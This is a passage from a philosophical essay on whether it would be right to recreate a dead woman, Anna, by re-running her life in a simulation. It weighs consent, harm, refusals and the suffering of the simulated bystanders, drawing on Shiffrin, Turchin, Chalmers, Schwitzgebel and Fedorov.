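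Shiffrin thought the comparison failed. The rescuer prevents a death, but Jimmy's parents didn't save him from anything, because he didn't exist before his conception. She compared them to a rich man, Wealthy, who can give away his money only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. One brick breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who would otherwise have got no gold. Even if the gold is worth more to Unlucky than an unbroken arm, Shiffrin thought Wealthy owed him damages. Another example in the notes is closer to Anna's case. Burning a man's arm without his consent is permissible if it keeps the fire from his face, but much less clearly permissible if the aim is to make his face staggeringly attractive.

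The underlying disagreement is about what harm is. Many people place harm and benefit on a single scale, so that an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. Shiffrin objects that this view makes failing to help someone look like harming them. She treats harms as conditions that are bad in themselves, such as pain, and that put a person's circumstances sharply at odds with her will.

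Clara might answer that consent explains the examples better. Anyone drowning would agree to a broken arm in order to be saved, while Unlucky might have preferred to keep his arm intact and do without the gold. Shiffrin replies that the two cases would differ even if both people were equally likely to agree. She adds that it is harder to guess what people would accept in return for a benefit, because the value of a benefit is more personal. If Shiffrin is right, Clara has to show that the burns save Anna from some harm, not just that Anna would probably have agreed to them.

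The notes also describe a rival model that keeps the single scale but gives losses more weight than equal gains and counts each further gain for less. This model is more favorable to Clara, since 1,000 good years might still outweigh 30 terrible days. But the nine-hundredth year would add less than the first, so promising more centuries would be a poor way to make up for more burning.

Critics often object that Shiffrin's argument seems to condemn all parents, since every child suffers something and none consented to birth. She largely accepts this. She doesn't conclude that nobody should have children, but she thinks parents are liable for the burdens they impose, and that this helps to explain why the law makes them pay child support. A reader may be surer that ordinary parents owe no damages than that Wealthy does, and so reject the argument. That would give Clara little defense, because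 she knows the date of the fire, while ordinary parents take a chance on how their child's life will go.

So if recreating Anna is a gift, Clara owes the re-run person compensation for the repeated suffering, even if Clara was allowed to go ahead. The 1,000 years can't serve as that compensation because they are the gift itself, like the gold brick.

### Rescue or gift

According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Shiffrin would presumably accept that her argument doesn't apply if people exist before their conception and have an interest in being conceived. On the pattern view, Anna nearly fits this description. She existed for 75 years before Clara started the simulation, and she lost something when she died.

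Paramedics who restart a stopped heart often break the patient's ribs, and nobody describes the years that follow as a gift to someone new. If survival requires only the right pattern, Clara's re-run is a rescue in the same way, after a longer gap. All 1,000 years seem to count as part of the rescue, even though Anna would have died by 85 anyway and so had at most ten of them. A doctor who cures a patient with a new drug has saved her for as long as she then lives, even if an older drug would have given her only a year.

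On the continuity view, re-running the life is clearly a gift rather than a rescue. The re-run person won't exist unless Clara acts, whereas a drowning woman is in the water whether or not anyone comes.

The rescue account has a problem even if the pattern view is right. Clara could start the second life on the night before the fire, as she would after a refusal in the quiet room. If the woman of 40 is Anna, Clara would then have rescued her from death without making anyone burn. Simulating the fire would add only the 35 years that followed.

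A defender could answer that the woman of 40 isn't enough like the woman who died, so stopping early would leave the real Anna dead. But the girl Ben beats is even less like the woman who died, so Clara would be hurting one person to rescue another. Shiffrin's permission doesn't cover that, because it applies to harming someone for her own sake. The defender could instead say that the girl and the old woman are both Anna because a chain of small changes links them. But then Clara could also rescue Anna by stopping at 40, or at five. This reasoning becomes absurd if it is taken far enough, because a newborn with Anna's DNA is at the start of the same chain, and nobody thinks that raising Anna's clone would save Anna from death.

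The best solution is probably to say that losing 35 years of one's memories and character is a great harm, though not a death. People with brain disease might well accept 30 days of agony to avoid it. The woman who died at 75 had those years to lose, but the woman of 40 hasn't lived them yet, so to her the fire looks much more like suffering she would go through to receive a gift. Even if they are one person, the fire may be part of a rescue from her standpoint at 75 but not at 40, on the night before the fire.

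### What Anna would probably have said

Clara still wants to know what Anna would have chosen. In *Resurrection through simulation*, Cannell answers the objection about suffering by saying that very few people would rather not exist than suffer as they do. He adds that evolution weeds out those who would.

The second remark weakens the first. If evolution has removed the people who didn't want to live, the survivors would cling to life whether or not their lives were good. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo makes a similar point. When an imagined opponent asks why unhappy people stay alive, Philo answers, "We are terrified, not bribed to the continuance of our existence." Someone who goes on living out of fear of death hasn't said that the life was worth its pains.

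People who love their lives and want to go on living may still not want to repeat them. At 70, Anna might have been very glad to be alive, but the fire was over by then. Derek Parfit described a patient who wakes in hospital unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, because those would be over. Re-running a life means that somebody has to face pain that the person who first lived it had stopped minding.

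One of Hume's characters, Demea, comes close to discussing this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* describes him as an orthodox theologian. Demea suggests asking your acquaintances whether they would live the last ten or twenty years again. He is sure they would say no, but would add that the next twenty will be better. He finds it contradictory that the same people complain that life is both short and miserable.

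This is roughly what one would expect Anna to say about Clara's offer, and it isn't really a contradiction. Demea's acquaintances would want the 1,000 years, which are the better future they hope for, but would turn down the re-run. They might accept both together, but Demea didn't offer them a reward for reliving the past.

He also didn't ask anybody. Cleanthes says he feels little or none of this misery himself, and reckons that people have a hundred enjoyments for every vexation. Philo replies that pain is far more intense than pleasure, so an hour of it can outweigh a month of ordinary contentment, and that nobody could add up all the pleasures and pains in any case.

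Three psychologists have since tried to measure something of the kind. The blog post *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) relays the account of their study in William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. At random times of day, 8,500 people wrote down what they were doing and how long it would last. They then said whether they would skip to the end of it if everything would turn out as though they had done it. Someone making tea, for example, would blink and find herself drinking it. On average they chose to skip 40 per cent of their waking hours, which the blogger calculates is 23 years of a typical American adulthood.

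Fast Company Middle East adds that bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60 per cent of the good ones, and outweighed them for more than a tenth of participants. The sample leaned towards richer and better-educated people, so a representative sample might show worse results. All these figures are second-hand, because the blogger couldn't find the original study, which was unpublished at the time.

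A commuter may skip the train simply because she is looking forward to dinner, so the blogger goes too far in concluding that people regard whatever they skip as worse than nothing. For most participants the good still outweighed the bad, which gives Cannell some support. But the psychologists' question is very close to an offer of blunting, because it keeps every result of an experience and removes only the experience. If people would skip making tea on those terms, hardly anyone would choose to feel 30 days of burns. Clara can't learn from the study how many people would accept the burns if skipping them meant coming back as a slightly different person.

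Relatives are worse than they expect at predicting what someone would choose, so the daughter may need statistics even if she feels that knowing her mother is enough. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies that asked patients which treatments they would want and asked their relatives or other representatives to guess. The guesses were right 68 per cent of the time. People can be unreliable even about themselves. A commenter under Cannell's post imagined hearing that he had six weeks to live and expected to feel relieved and rather joyful, but then said he doubted that he really would.

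If Anna left no instructions, the most plausible guess is that she would have liked the second life and wanted Clara to leave out the fire. Clara can therefore presume consent to a blunted simulation much more easily than to a complete one. Once the blunted Anna is awake in her second life, Clara can also ask her whether she would have wanted the fire. Her answer would be better evidence than a guess, but by then Clara would have little reason to simulate the fire.

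### When Anna says no

Suppose Anna did hear of such simulations, and wrote at 70 that the ward had been bad enough the first time and that nobody was to simulate any part of her life.

In emergency medicine, doctors can presume that an unconscious patient consents to treatment, but not if they know she has refused it. In 1979 an Ontario doctor, David Shulman, treated Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash. A nurse found a signed card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood in any circumstances. Shulman gave her a transfusion anyway, and it may well have saved her life. She sued him and won $20,000. He argued that he couldn't know whether she still meant what the card said, or had understood the risk when she signed it, but the courts held that the card bound him. Anna also refused, so by the same rule we can't presume that she consents to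 being recreated, even if recreating her is a rescue.

To find out whether the re-run person would change her mind if asked at 40, as Clara might hope, Clara would have to run 40 years of a life against Anna's instructions.

Turchin lists resurrection against a person's will among the ethical problems of his proposal. The simplest of his several replies is that if people don't want to be simulated at all, the AI would use stand-ins for them wherever they appear in other people's lives. He expects such refusals mainly from 21st-century people who know the circles where these ideas are discussed. People who died earlier never had the chance to refuse.

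Using a stand-in respects Anna's refusal, provided that it feels nothing. A stand-in that passes Ben's friends in the street can be very crude. One that brings up Clara has to comfort, scold and joke like Anna for years, and a model good enough to do that might be a person. Anna might also object to Clara putting Anna's private life on show, even if the stand-in felt nothing. If other people could be brought back only if Anna was too, somebody might argue that she had a duty to take part.

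For the random minds that an AI might generate to fill gaps in the record, Turchin suggests treating the wish for resurrection as a setting and never running a mind with it switched off. This would spare unwilling minds, but everyone the AI ran would approve of what it did, and their approval would be no more informative than the love of life that evolution left in Cannell's survivors. If Clara doesn't know what Anna wanted and leaves the setting on, she can't learn anything about the original Anna from the re-run person's gratitude.

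Turchin thinks a future civilisation could usually solve the problem that made someone kill themselves or grow tired of life, such as unrequited love, humiliation or severe pain. This argument has some merit, since doctors often treat a suicidal patient against her will because they expect her wish to die to pass. But Anna isn't in a crisis or tired of life. She refuses because of the pain in the simulation, which Clara could avoid only by bringing her back some other way, if Anna's refusal allows that.

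In extreme cases, he would split the person in two. One personality would contain the parts that want to live, and the other the parts that want to disappear. The AI would then turn off the second personality.

Making a willing Anna by removing her doubts and weariness overrides her refusal. Most people who make a hard decision have some wish to do the opposite, but they decide as whole people. A woman who turns down a job in another city may still want to go, but that wish doesn't mean she has accepted the job. Almost everyone has some part that wants to live, so the procedure would produce a willing Anna however firmly she had refused. On the pattern view, her doubts and weariness are also part of the pattern, so removing them may leave a more cheerful person who isn't Anna.

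Turchin's remaining reply is that someone who refuses out of fear of an evil AI makes it more likely that, if she is recreated at all, an evil AI has done it. Suppose that ten civilisations could each recreate Anna, and that nine are kind and one is cruel. If she doesn't refuse, nine of the ten recreated Annas are treated well. If she refuses, the nine kind civilisations obey and the cruel one doesn't, so the only recreated Anna is tortured. Turchin concludes that a simulator probably shouldn't take such a refusal literally, but should work out what she would want if she knew this.

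The refusal doesn't add any torture, though. One Anna is tortured either way, but refusing changes the proportion of her copies who are. That proportion matters if Anna should think of herself as a random pick from all her future copies, as Turchin reasons. If she instead wants as few people as possible to go through the ward, refusing helps, because it prevents nine re-runs out of ten.

Reading a refusal this way may be fair when the person's only reason was a fear of cruel simulators and she had misjudged what her refusal would do. Doctors can likewise question a refusal that rests on a factual mistake, preferably by explaining the mistake to the patient. But Anna refused because of the fire, which the kind simulators would repeat too, so the argument doesn't apply to her reason. If she had read Turchin's paper and still refused, there would be no mistake to correct. Turchin also suggests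 that civilisations elsewhere with different ethics may resurrect her whatever she wants. That may be true, but Clara isn't entitled to do it just because others might.

### Whether the dead can be wronged

Anna is dead when Clara reads her letter, so it isn't obvious whom Clara would wrong by ignoring it. On the pattern view, she would wrong a living person, because the woman in the ward is Anna, who refused. On the continuity view, the woman in the ward is a different person who never refused anything. Clara wrongs that woman by burning her, but if ignoring the letter is a further wrong, it must be a wrong to Anna, who no longer exists.

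Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it comes we don't exist. Many philosophers conclude that nothing can harm the dead. Ernest Partridge, in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981), argued that interests end with the person who had them. He thought we should still honour the wishes of the dead, because living people want to trust that others will honour their wishes after they die.

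George Pitcher, in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), answered that the victim is the person as she was when alive. If Clara runs the simulation, she makes it true that Anna at 70 had a wish that was going to fail, which was bad for Anna even though she didn't know it. This doesn't require the future to cause anything in the past. Pitcher compared it to the world blowing up during the next presidency, which would make it true that the current president is the second to last. Feinberg took up this account in *Harm to Others* (1984).

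Hume's last wishes are a useful test of Pitcher's and Partridge's views. Hume Texts Online records that Adam Smith was reluctant to publish the *Dialogues*, so less than three weeks before he died in August 1776, Hume left his manuscripts to his printer and asked for the book to appear within two years. If it hadn't appeared after two and a half, the property was to return to his nephew, who eventually published it. Pitcher's view implies that if the nephew had burned it instead, he would have harmed Hume, who cared a great deal about the book, while Partridge's implies that he would have deprived readers and damaged a useful custom.

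Pitcher's account seems closer to how people think about betrayal. A man whose friends mock him behind his back has a worse life than he believes, even if he never finds out. Critics reply that he could have found out, whereas the dead can't. But the mockery doesn't seem bad for him only because he might have overheard it.

Clara might prefer Epicurus's view that nothing can be bad for the dead, since it would let her treat the letter as having no moral force. But then being dead isn't bad for Anna either, and there is nothing to rescue her from. The simulation would be at most a gift, and on Shiffrin's view, Clara needs consent for that.

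## The other people in the simulated life

Suppose again that Anna asked for the re-run, burns included, and that her consent is valid. Re-running her life still requires simulating other people who never agreed to it, including her husband Ben, the nurses in the ward, and the man in the next bed, who died of his burns during her second week there.

### Why Turchin would simulate everyone

Turchin wants to simulate everybody so that the work of simulating the people around each person isn't wasted. Each mind also takes less work to reconstruct, because one piece of evidence helps with many minds. For example, the AI can use evidence that a town had a tower to infer that everyone there knew the tower and that somebody built it. Turchin calls the plan "morally effective" because everybody gets a chance to come back.

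A simulation that uses fewer resources per mind can still use more in total. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* notes that a planet-sized simulation has many more people and distant events in it than a city-sized one. Clara wants one woman back, so simulating billions of strangers would be an odd way to avoid waste, especially as many of them suffered worse than Anna did.

Keeping the simulation small is hard, though. Suppose Ben hit his sister because their father hit him. Clara may then have to simulate beatings that Anna never saw to get Ben right, and a miserable childhood for the father to get him right. She has to stop somewhere, and wherever she does, errors at the edge of the simulation will spread to Anna.

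### What Anna's consent leaves out

Anna can give Clara permission to burn her, but not to burn the man in the next bed. A patient's consent to an operation doesn't permit the surgeon to operate on her roommate, however much that would help the patient recover.

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. This allows many ordinary ways of using people. A passenger can use a bus driver to get to work, for example, because the driver took the job and can leave it. On a common reading of Kant, you use someone merely as a means when your plan depends on them in a way they had no chance to refuse. Clara's plan seems to do this. She includes the man's death in the simulation because Anna heard it, and he can't refuse because he doesn't know that anyone is bringing Anna back.

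Clara needs only his groans and would certainly be glad to have them without his pain, so a defender could call the pain a side effect. But an interrogator who tortures a prisoner would also be glad to get the information without the pain, and he still uses the pain to get it.

Turchin's plan gives the man a second life too, so the simulator would be acting partly for his sake. This is an improvement, but it puts him in the same position as Anna, so the simulator now needs his consent as well as hers, or a good reason to presume it. The burns came at the end of his life, so he could be brought back without them and lose only a few days of memories. He has little reason to accept the burns, except as a favour to a stranger.

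Ben has a different complaint. If the simulated boy is about to lower his fist without hitting his sister, the simulator may treat this as an error and make him hit her. He then grows up feeling guilty about something the simulator partly did.

Clara herself is the only bystander she can ask, because the simulation also includes her as a girl, crying in the hospital corridor. Clara might gladly agree to live through that again, but her agreement may not count as the girl's. She is alive and running the simulation while the girl cries inside it, and even people who accept the pattern view find it hard to call them the same person while both exist.

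A simulator might try to solve the problem by building bystanders who would agree to suffer. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially worried about people creating human-level AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its makers. If Clara adjusted the man in the next bed until he was happy to burn for Anna, his agreement would be evidence only that the adjustment had worked.

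### Whether a stand-in could feel nothing

Replacing the other people with stand-ins would avoid repeating their suffering, if the stand-ins felt nothing. Bostrom calls such stand-ins "shadow-people", simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing odd. He says it isn't clear how much less computing power they would need than fully simulated people.

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers tests how much an unfeeling double would matter. A runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless you steer it into five zombies, which in philosophy are near-duplicates of people that have no experience at all. Most people he has polled would steer into the zombies. He is less sure when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. So there is a slight possibility of wronging something that feels nothing, but Clara should worry much more that her stand-ins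 do feel.

Chalmers thinks a perfect simulation of Ben's brain would be conscious, so it couldn't serve as a stand-in. He could be wrong, and in the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality Virtual Worlds and the Problems of Philosophy* he allows that simulated worlds might turn out to be "worlds of zombies". If they did, the re-run Anna would be a zombie too, and Clara would have no reason to run her. If Anna can feel, a stand-in has to produce Ben's behaviour through a different process from the one in Ben's brain.

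A post on a discussion forum, *I just realised that infinite processing power creates a weird moral dilema*, describes a machine that looks up its answers in an infinitely large database, which lists every possible input with the right output. The post argues that the machine computes nothing, so nobody suffers, just as nobody suffers inside a library book about genocide.

Such a table would have to be enormous. If Anna could make any of ten remarks each minute, an hour's talk with Ben could go in 10⁶⁰ ways, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. The obvious way to fill in the table is to simulate Ben in every conversation and record what he says, but then the suffering happens while the simulator is writing the table.

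A more practical answer is to use an actor. People scream on stage every night without being hurt. A conscious AI that had agreed to the job could play the dying man, and Anna would hear the same groans without anyone being burned. So something could behave just like a man in agony without being in agony. Whether it could do so with no experience at all is a separate question, and Clara doesn't need to answer it for the ward.

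Ben is harder to play because the actor has to work out what he would say at thousands of family meals. A good enough prediction of Ben might contain a person, just as one of Anna might.

### How much of each person Anna needs

How detailed a stand-in must be is an engineering question. It depends on what reaches Anna, and on how much that changes her.

| Person | What reaches Anna | What might be enough |
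|---|---|---|
| Passenger on a bus | A face and a cough | A moving picture |
| Man in the next bed | Groans and a few talks at night | An actor |
| Ben | Blows, threats and years of meals | A detailed model, perhaps a person |
| Her husband | Decades of conversation | Probably a person |

If Ben's letters survive, the stand-in can send them word for word. Imitating his violence requires reproducing less of him than imitating his conversation, because the effect of a blow depends mostly on its force and on the look on his face. Cruelty from a distance may be quite easy to imitate, but the husband who listened to Anna for 40 years is harder.

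Some of the models between the bus passenger and the husband will have a status nobody can settle. *The Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) discusses AI systems that may be persons or may fall far short of it. If we treat them as persons, we risk sacrificing human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we don't, we may do them terrible wrongs. Clara can avoid this dilemma more easily than most people by not making such models, though she would then have to accept a less accurate Anna, or none.

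Stand-ins also have a drawback for Anna. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise designers not to build things that attract moral concern they don't deserve. A stand-in husband would go against this advice, since he exists only for Anna to love. In the interview, Chalmers gives the case of someone who cares about having a faithful partner, doesn't have one, and dies happy without finding out. He thinks most people would say this life went worse than it seemed to.

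How bad this is for the re-run person depends on whether she is Anna. On the pattern view she is, so she did have a real husband the first time. On the continuity view she is a different person, and the only husband she ever had was not a real person.

### The Simming Problem

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described this difficulty in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), one of his novels about a far-future civilisation called the Culture. He called it the Simming Problem and asked of such simulations, "How true to life was it morally justified to be?"

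In Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, simulators try to predict what a society will do. Usually they can use equations for things like public opinion. Sometimes, though, they get useful answers only by modelling individuals in such detail that the models hope and suffer as the originals would. Most people in the novel think these models have the same rights as the originals, including the right to life, so switching off the simulation at the end of a run amounts to genocide. *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata* connects this to the simulations that social scientists already run, and describes the problem as one in which simulated agents become harder to distinguish morally from real people as they become more accurate.

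Banks describes several responses. A few civilisations create whole populations and delete them without a qualm. Others think deletion is harmless if it is instant and nobody expects it. Most either avoid making such populations or accept from the start that they will have to run them indefinitely.

Clara is worse off than Banks's forecasters in one respect, because they can accept a vaguer forecast or try the policy on a small scale first. She wants a particular person, so the simulation has to be accurate about the people closest to Anna. But she could give everyone in the simulation a second life, an option Banks's civilisations don't discuss.

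### When Anna's simulated life ends

Suppose Clara plans only for her mother, Anna. When the simulated Anna dies at 75, Clara moves her mind to its second life. The simulation still contains a grieving daughter, Anna's old friends and the children next door, none of whom Clara needs any longer.

Even if the other simulated people felt no pain, it could still be wrong for her to delete them. Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, who are conscious and have projects but feel no pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He asks readers who disagree to suppose that our world is a simulation whose makers could save one of themselves by killing five of us.

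Clara can bring Anna back by running a simulation only if running it makes a difference. This is a problem for a defence of deletion that people sometimes give, which compares it to stopping a computer that is printing the digits of pi. They argue that nobody can destroy the rest of a simulated life because it is a mathematical fact, like the later digits, which are the same whether or not they are printed. If that were right, starting a simulation would make no difference either.

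Another defence is that the neighbours owe Clara their existence, so they can't complain that it was short. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that creating someone doesn't excuse killing him. In their example, a couple have a son, give him a happy life, and kill him painlessly on his ninth birthday because they would rather spend the money on a boat. They wouldn't have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, also reject the idea that artificial beings matter less because we made them.

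The simulated daughter is a special case because, on the pattern view, she has a sort of survivor in the living Clara, who has nearly all her memories and has already lived past the point where the simulation stops. The simulated children next door may have no such survivor. If Clara can't afford to keep them running, she should at least save them and restart them when she can, and they wouldn't notice the pause.

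### A god's obligations and Chomanski's genie

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who create a human-level AI owe it more than they owe a stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and for many of its features. They compare the relationship to that of parent and child. They think someone who runs a simulated world, and can cause disasters in it or go back to a save point, is more like a deity than a parent. That person would have "the obligations of a god", probably including a duty to see that nobody inside suffers needlessly.

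Clara can say that the man in the next bed does not die "needlessly", since his death is needed for Anna, but he doesn't need it himself. Parents may put a child through painful treatment for that child's own good, but they may not burn one child to improve another's memory. At the very least, Clara must remove any pain that makes no difference to Anna, such as a nurse's migraine on her day off.

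Chomanski is more concerned with what simulators might do with their power. He starts from a definition on which a person is vulnerable to you if she needs something to flourish and can get it only from you, and you are free to withhold it. Simulated people are extremely vulnerable in this sense, since anyone with access to the machine can change or delete them.

Chomanski asks when it is permissible to put someone in that position. In his example, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child with good prospects of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alone change the child's moods, intelligence and character, or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks Balthasar is permitted to accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if they are selfish and often enjoy hurting others. Real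 people are somewhere in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions would restrain Balthasar.

Chomanski distrusts the usual institutions because they too rely on imperfect people. Interest groups could capture a licensing body. Several studies found that child-protection investigations made no difference to children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect their subjects. He prefers a competitive system in which simulated people would earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose their country of citizenship, and leave if they were treated badly.

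This wouldn't help the man in the next bed or the re-run Anna, and he has only simulated wages to pay with. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages. That would suit the man better, and he would never need to know about the lawsuit. Chomanski admits that this would give the outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse, and suggests that liability insurers might help to limit the problem.

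His argument also seems to leave out the most troubling fact about Clara, which is that her plan requires the man to suffer. Balthasar may accept in the just world because nothing in his plan requires the child to suffer. Even if Clara were completely trustworthy and touched the controls only to follow the records, the man would still burn to death. Better institutions can stop a simulator from abusing her power, but here the harm is part of the plan they would be supervising.

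### Whether anyone must be re-run for others

A supporter of resurrection might reply that bystanders who never agreed ought to agree. If Ben can't be brought back accurately without his sister Anna, perhaps she has a duty to go through her childhood again for him, even if she has refused.

The natural comparison is with duties of easy rescue. In Peter Singer's example, a man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Most people think the duty ends when rescue requires a large sacrifice. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp give him marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but wouldn't order the operation, and McFall died soon afterwards.

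Donating marrow is unpleasant, but years of beatings or 30 days of burns are far worse. If a court won't force a living man to donate marrow to save his cousin's life, it is hard to see how Clara could impose the beatings or the burns on Anna. But Singer would ask for more than easy rescue. He thinks we should prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, so Ben's 1,000 years might outweigh Anna's pain.

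But Ben may get his 1,000 years even if Anna refuses. With a stand-in sister, the simulator could still produce a less accurate Ben. If he would still be Ben, Anna is refusing to suffer so that he will remember his childhood better, which is different from refusing to pull him out of the pond.

It is also unclear who would have the duty. The original Anna is dead and can't act, and the re-run girl doesn't know that anyone needs her. On the continuity view, the girl also isn't the person who was supposed to owe the duty. At most, Anna could have had duties while she was alive, such as leaving her DNA and diaries for other people's simulations. Leaving them might count as an easy rescue if she didn't mind strangers reading the diaries.

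A better argument for a duty to accept the repeated suffering appeals to fairness. In a simulation of everybody, each person comes back accurately because the others went through their lives again. Someone who wants to come back but asks for a stand-in to take her share of the pain looks like a free rider. This argument has some force against a woman who signs up on those terms, but none against Anna if she refused to come back at all, because she isn't taking anything from the others.

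### A survivor whose life needs the victims

The hardest case is a person whose life was shaped by other people's deaths. Suppose Rosa was 30 when soldiers came to her village and killed 200 people, including her two sons. She lived to 80 and never stopped thinking about it. She asks for her life to be re-run, and says she would rather not come back at all than come back as someone it hadn't happened to.

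Rosa may be able to accept her own suffering that day, but she can't accept it for 200 others. Her sons were children, so they couldn't have accepted their own. A simulator who ran the massacre in full would be killing them again to complete their mother's memory, which is a clear case of using people merely as means.

The simulator may not have to put Rosa's sons through their deaths again. They died that day, so nothing in their later lives depends on it. The simulator could take their minds out of the simulation the night before and start their second lives from there. Stand-ins would replace them for a few hours, and would also play the soldiers, whom Rosa saw only briefly. Imitating a terrified child for a morning is probably much easier than imitating a husband for 40 years. Rosa would still go through the worst day of her life, but she would be the only one who did, and her sons would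 be waiting for her afterwards.

This doesn't work if the atrocity lasted for years. Suppose instead Rosa spent two years in a prison camp, where she shared a bunk with her sister until the sister starved to death. They talked every night, and what they said kept Rosa alive. A stand-in that could hold those conversations might well be a person, and if so, that person would starve too. If the sister left no instructions, the simulator can't presume she would agree to starve again to make the recreation of Rosa more accurate, although some sisters would. Rosa could still be recreated with a cruder version of those nights. She might not want to come back that way, but she can't decide that her sister should go back to the camp.

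## A choice between recreating the dead and creating new people

Clara might have a duty to bring Anna back even if Anna has no duty to burn again. The usual argument for such a duty is that the living owe their lives to the dead. The usual objection is that Clara could use the same computer to create somebody who never suffers.

### Fedorov's debt to the fathers

Nikolai Fedorov was a Moscow librarian whose followers published his main writings after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. He argued that children live at their parents' expense, because parents spend their strength on raising children, then grow old and die, and the children take their place. Fedorov thought this left each generation in debt to the one before, and that only life could repay the gift of life. He distrusted the idea of progress because it lets later generations enjoy what earlier ones suffered for.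 He wanted people to put the energy they spend on having children into restoring their ancestors, so he would choose the dead over new people.

A debt of this kind gives Clara less reason to re-run a life than it seems to. If Anna wrote that nobody was to simulate her, she has cancelled the debt. A debtor also can't normally repay a loan by injuring the lender. Fedorov's plan would have hurt nobody, so he didn't have to ask whether the duty still holds when repayment means 30 days of burning. Clara also never asked to be born. She may owe her mother gratitude, and perhaps care in old age, but few people think a child owes her parents anything as large as the life they gave her.

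The debt is least plausible when the parent was cruel. Suppose again that Ben's father beat him. *Very accurate ancestor simulation* holds that nobody deserves to stop existing, whatever they did, and would give cruel people a working conscience and a strong sense of empathy before releasing them. That might be a good way to treat the father once he is back, but it doesn't show that Ben has to bring him back.

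### Turchin's chain of duties

Turchin adopts Fedorov's duty and extends it. If Clara recreates only Anna, Anna will be lonely, and she will have the same duty to her own parents and other dead relatives, who will have it to theirs. Turchin concludes "by induction" that everyone who ever lived should come back, and maybe animals too.

No generation of our ancestors was clearly the first human one, so a duty that passes from child to parent without limit will reach apes, and eventually fish. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say where the duty stops, which the induction doesn't determine.

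The duties in the chain also fall on different people. Clara owes Anna, and the recreated Anna owes her parents, but it doesn't follow that Clara owes Anna's parents anything. Hiring somebody, similarly, doesn't make you liable for her debts. Clara still has some reason to help, since she brought Anna back knowing that Anna would miss them.

A duty owed only to parents would not cover a boy who died at nine, because he left no children to owe it. Turchin also mentions the bonds between spouses, friends, and parents and children, so his argument can include the boy through his parents, but the chain then depends more on love than on debt.

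A commenter on *Resurrection through simulation* predicted that people would create such a chain out of love, whether or not they had a duty to. The first people to become immortal would revive loved ones who had died just too early, who would then want to revive their own, and so on through history. Someone replied that the recreations would become less accurate with each generation. A recreated father would differ somewhat from the real one, and a recreated grandfather would differ more, though nobody alive could tell.

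Losing accuracy with each generation further back is a serious problem if the simulator owes a duty to each particular ancestor. If each step back keeps 90 per cent of the accuracy of the one before, only about 35 per cent is left after ten generations. Creating a largely invented man doesn't fulfil a duty owed to the real one, but the invented man would still have to live through a famine in order to exist.

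### The same computer for somebody new

Turchin says people often object that resurrection by simulation will add suffering to the world, use a lot of resources, and produce badly adapted people who need expensive rehabilitation. They think it would be better to create new, healthy people. A critic in the discussion of Cannell's post was willing to suppose that a joyful afterlife would outweigh the pain, but thought it would be better still to create new kinds of people who didn't need to suffer.

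Clara can simulate either Anna's life or that of the new person, Nora, who will have no childhood beatings, no fire and no mistaken beliefs about where she is.

Turchin answers that society doesn't reason this way about the living. It cares for disabled and terminally ill people even though paying surrogate mothers to carry healthy embryos would be much cheaper. But those patients would suffer if everyone neglected them, whereas Anna doesn't suffer while her records are in storage. On the pattern view, she is more like a patient in a coma, whom doctors wouldn't abandon to free money for a new baby. However, waking a coma patient doesn't usually require putting her through 30 days of burning, as recreating Anna would.

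Cannell expected the comparison with new people, and answers it in his post by appealing to what the living value. He thinks people value themselves most, then their families and friends, then people who resemble them, and strangers least. So he thinks recreating a specific person whom someone loves is sometimes clearly better than creating a generic person who never suffers. One commenter in the thread said they would rather share an afterlife with their grandparents than with somebody's "better designs", and asked who gets to decide which designs are better.

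Love justifies a good deal of favouritism. Clara may spend her savings on a hip replacement for her mother, Anna, rather than on two for strangers, and nobody will think badly of her. But favouring Anna normally means sparing her pain, whereas here Clara would put her through agony to have her company. It is also easier to argue that love permits Clara to recreate Anna than that it requires her to, and love gives no reason to recreate a farm worker from 1300 whom nobody alive has heard of. Cannell says many such people "may be brought along for the ride", in which case they would suffer again because somebody wanted to recreate a person they loved.

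Another reply in the thread appealed to self-interest, arguing that people who create minds will want the rule to be "rescue the dead" so that someone will rescue them when they die. This is a little like a pension system in which each generation pays for the last and hopes the next will do the same. But the argument doesn't support re-running Anna's life in particular. By the time Clara can simulate a life, she can probably have her own brain scanned before she dies. She could then support a rule of rescuing everyone who can be rescued painlessly, which would cover her but leave Anna's records in storage.

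### Whether having existed gives Anna priority

Clara's choice also depends on whether an outcome can be bad without being bad for anybody. On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. An *impersonal* view compares how much good and bad each outcome contains, whoever receives it.

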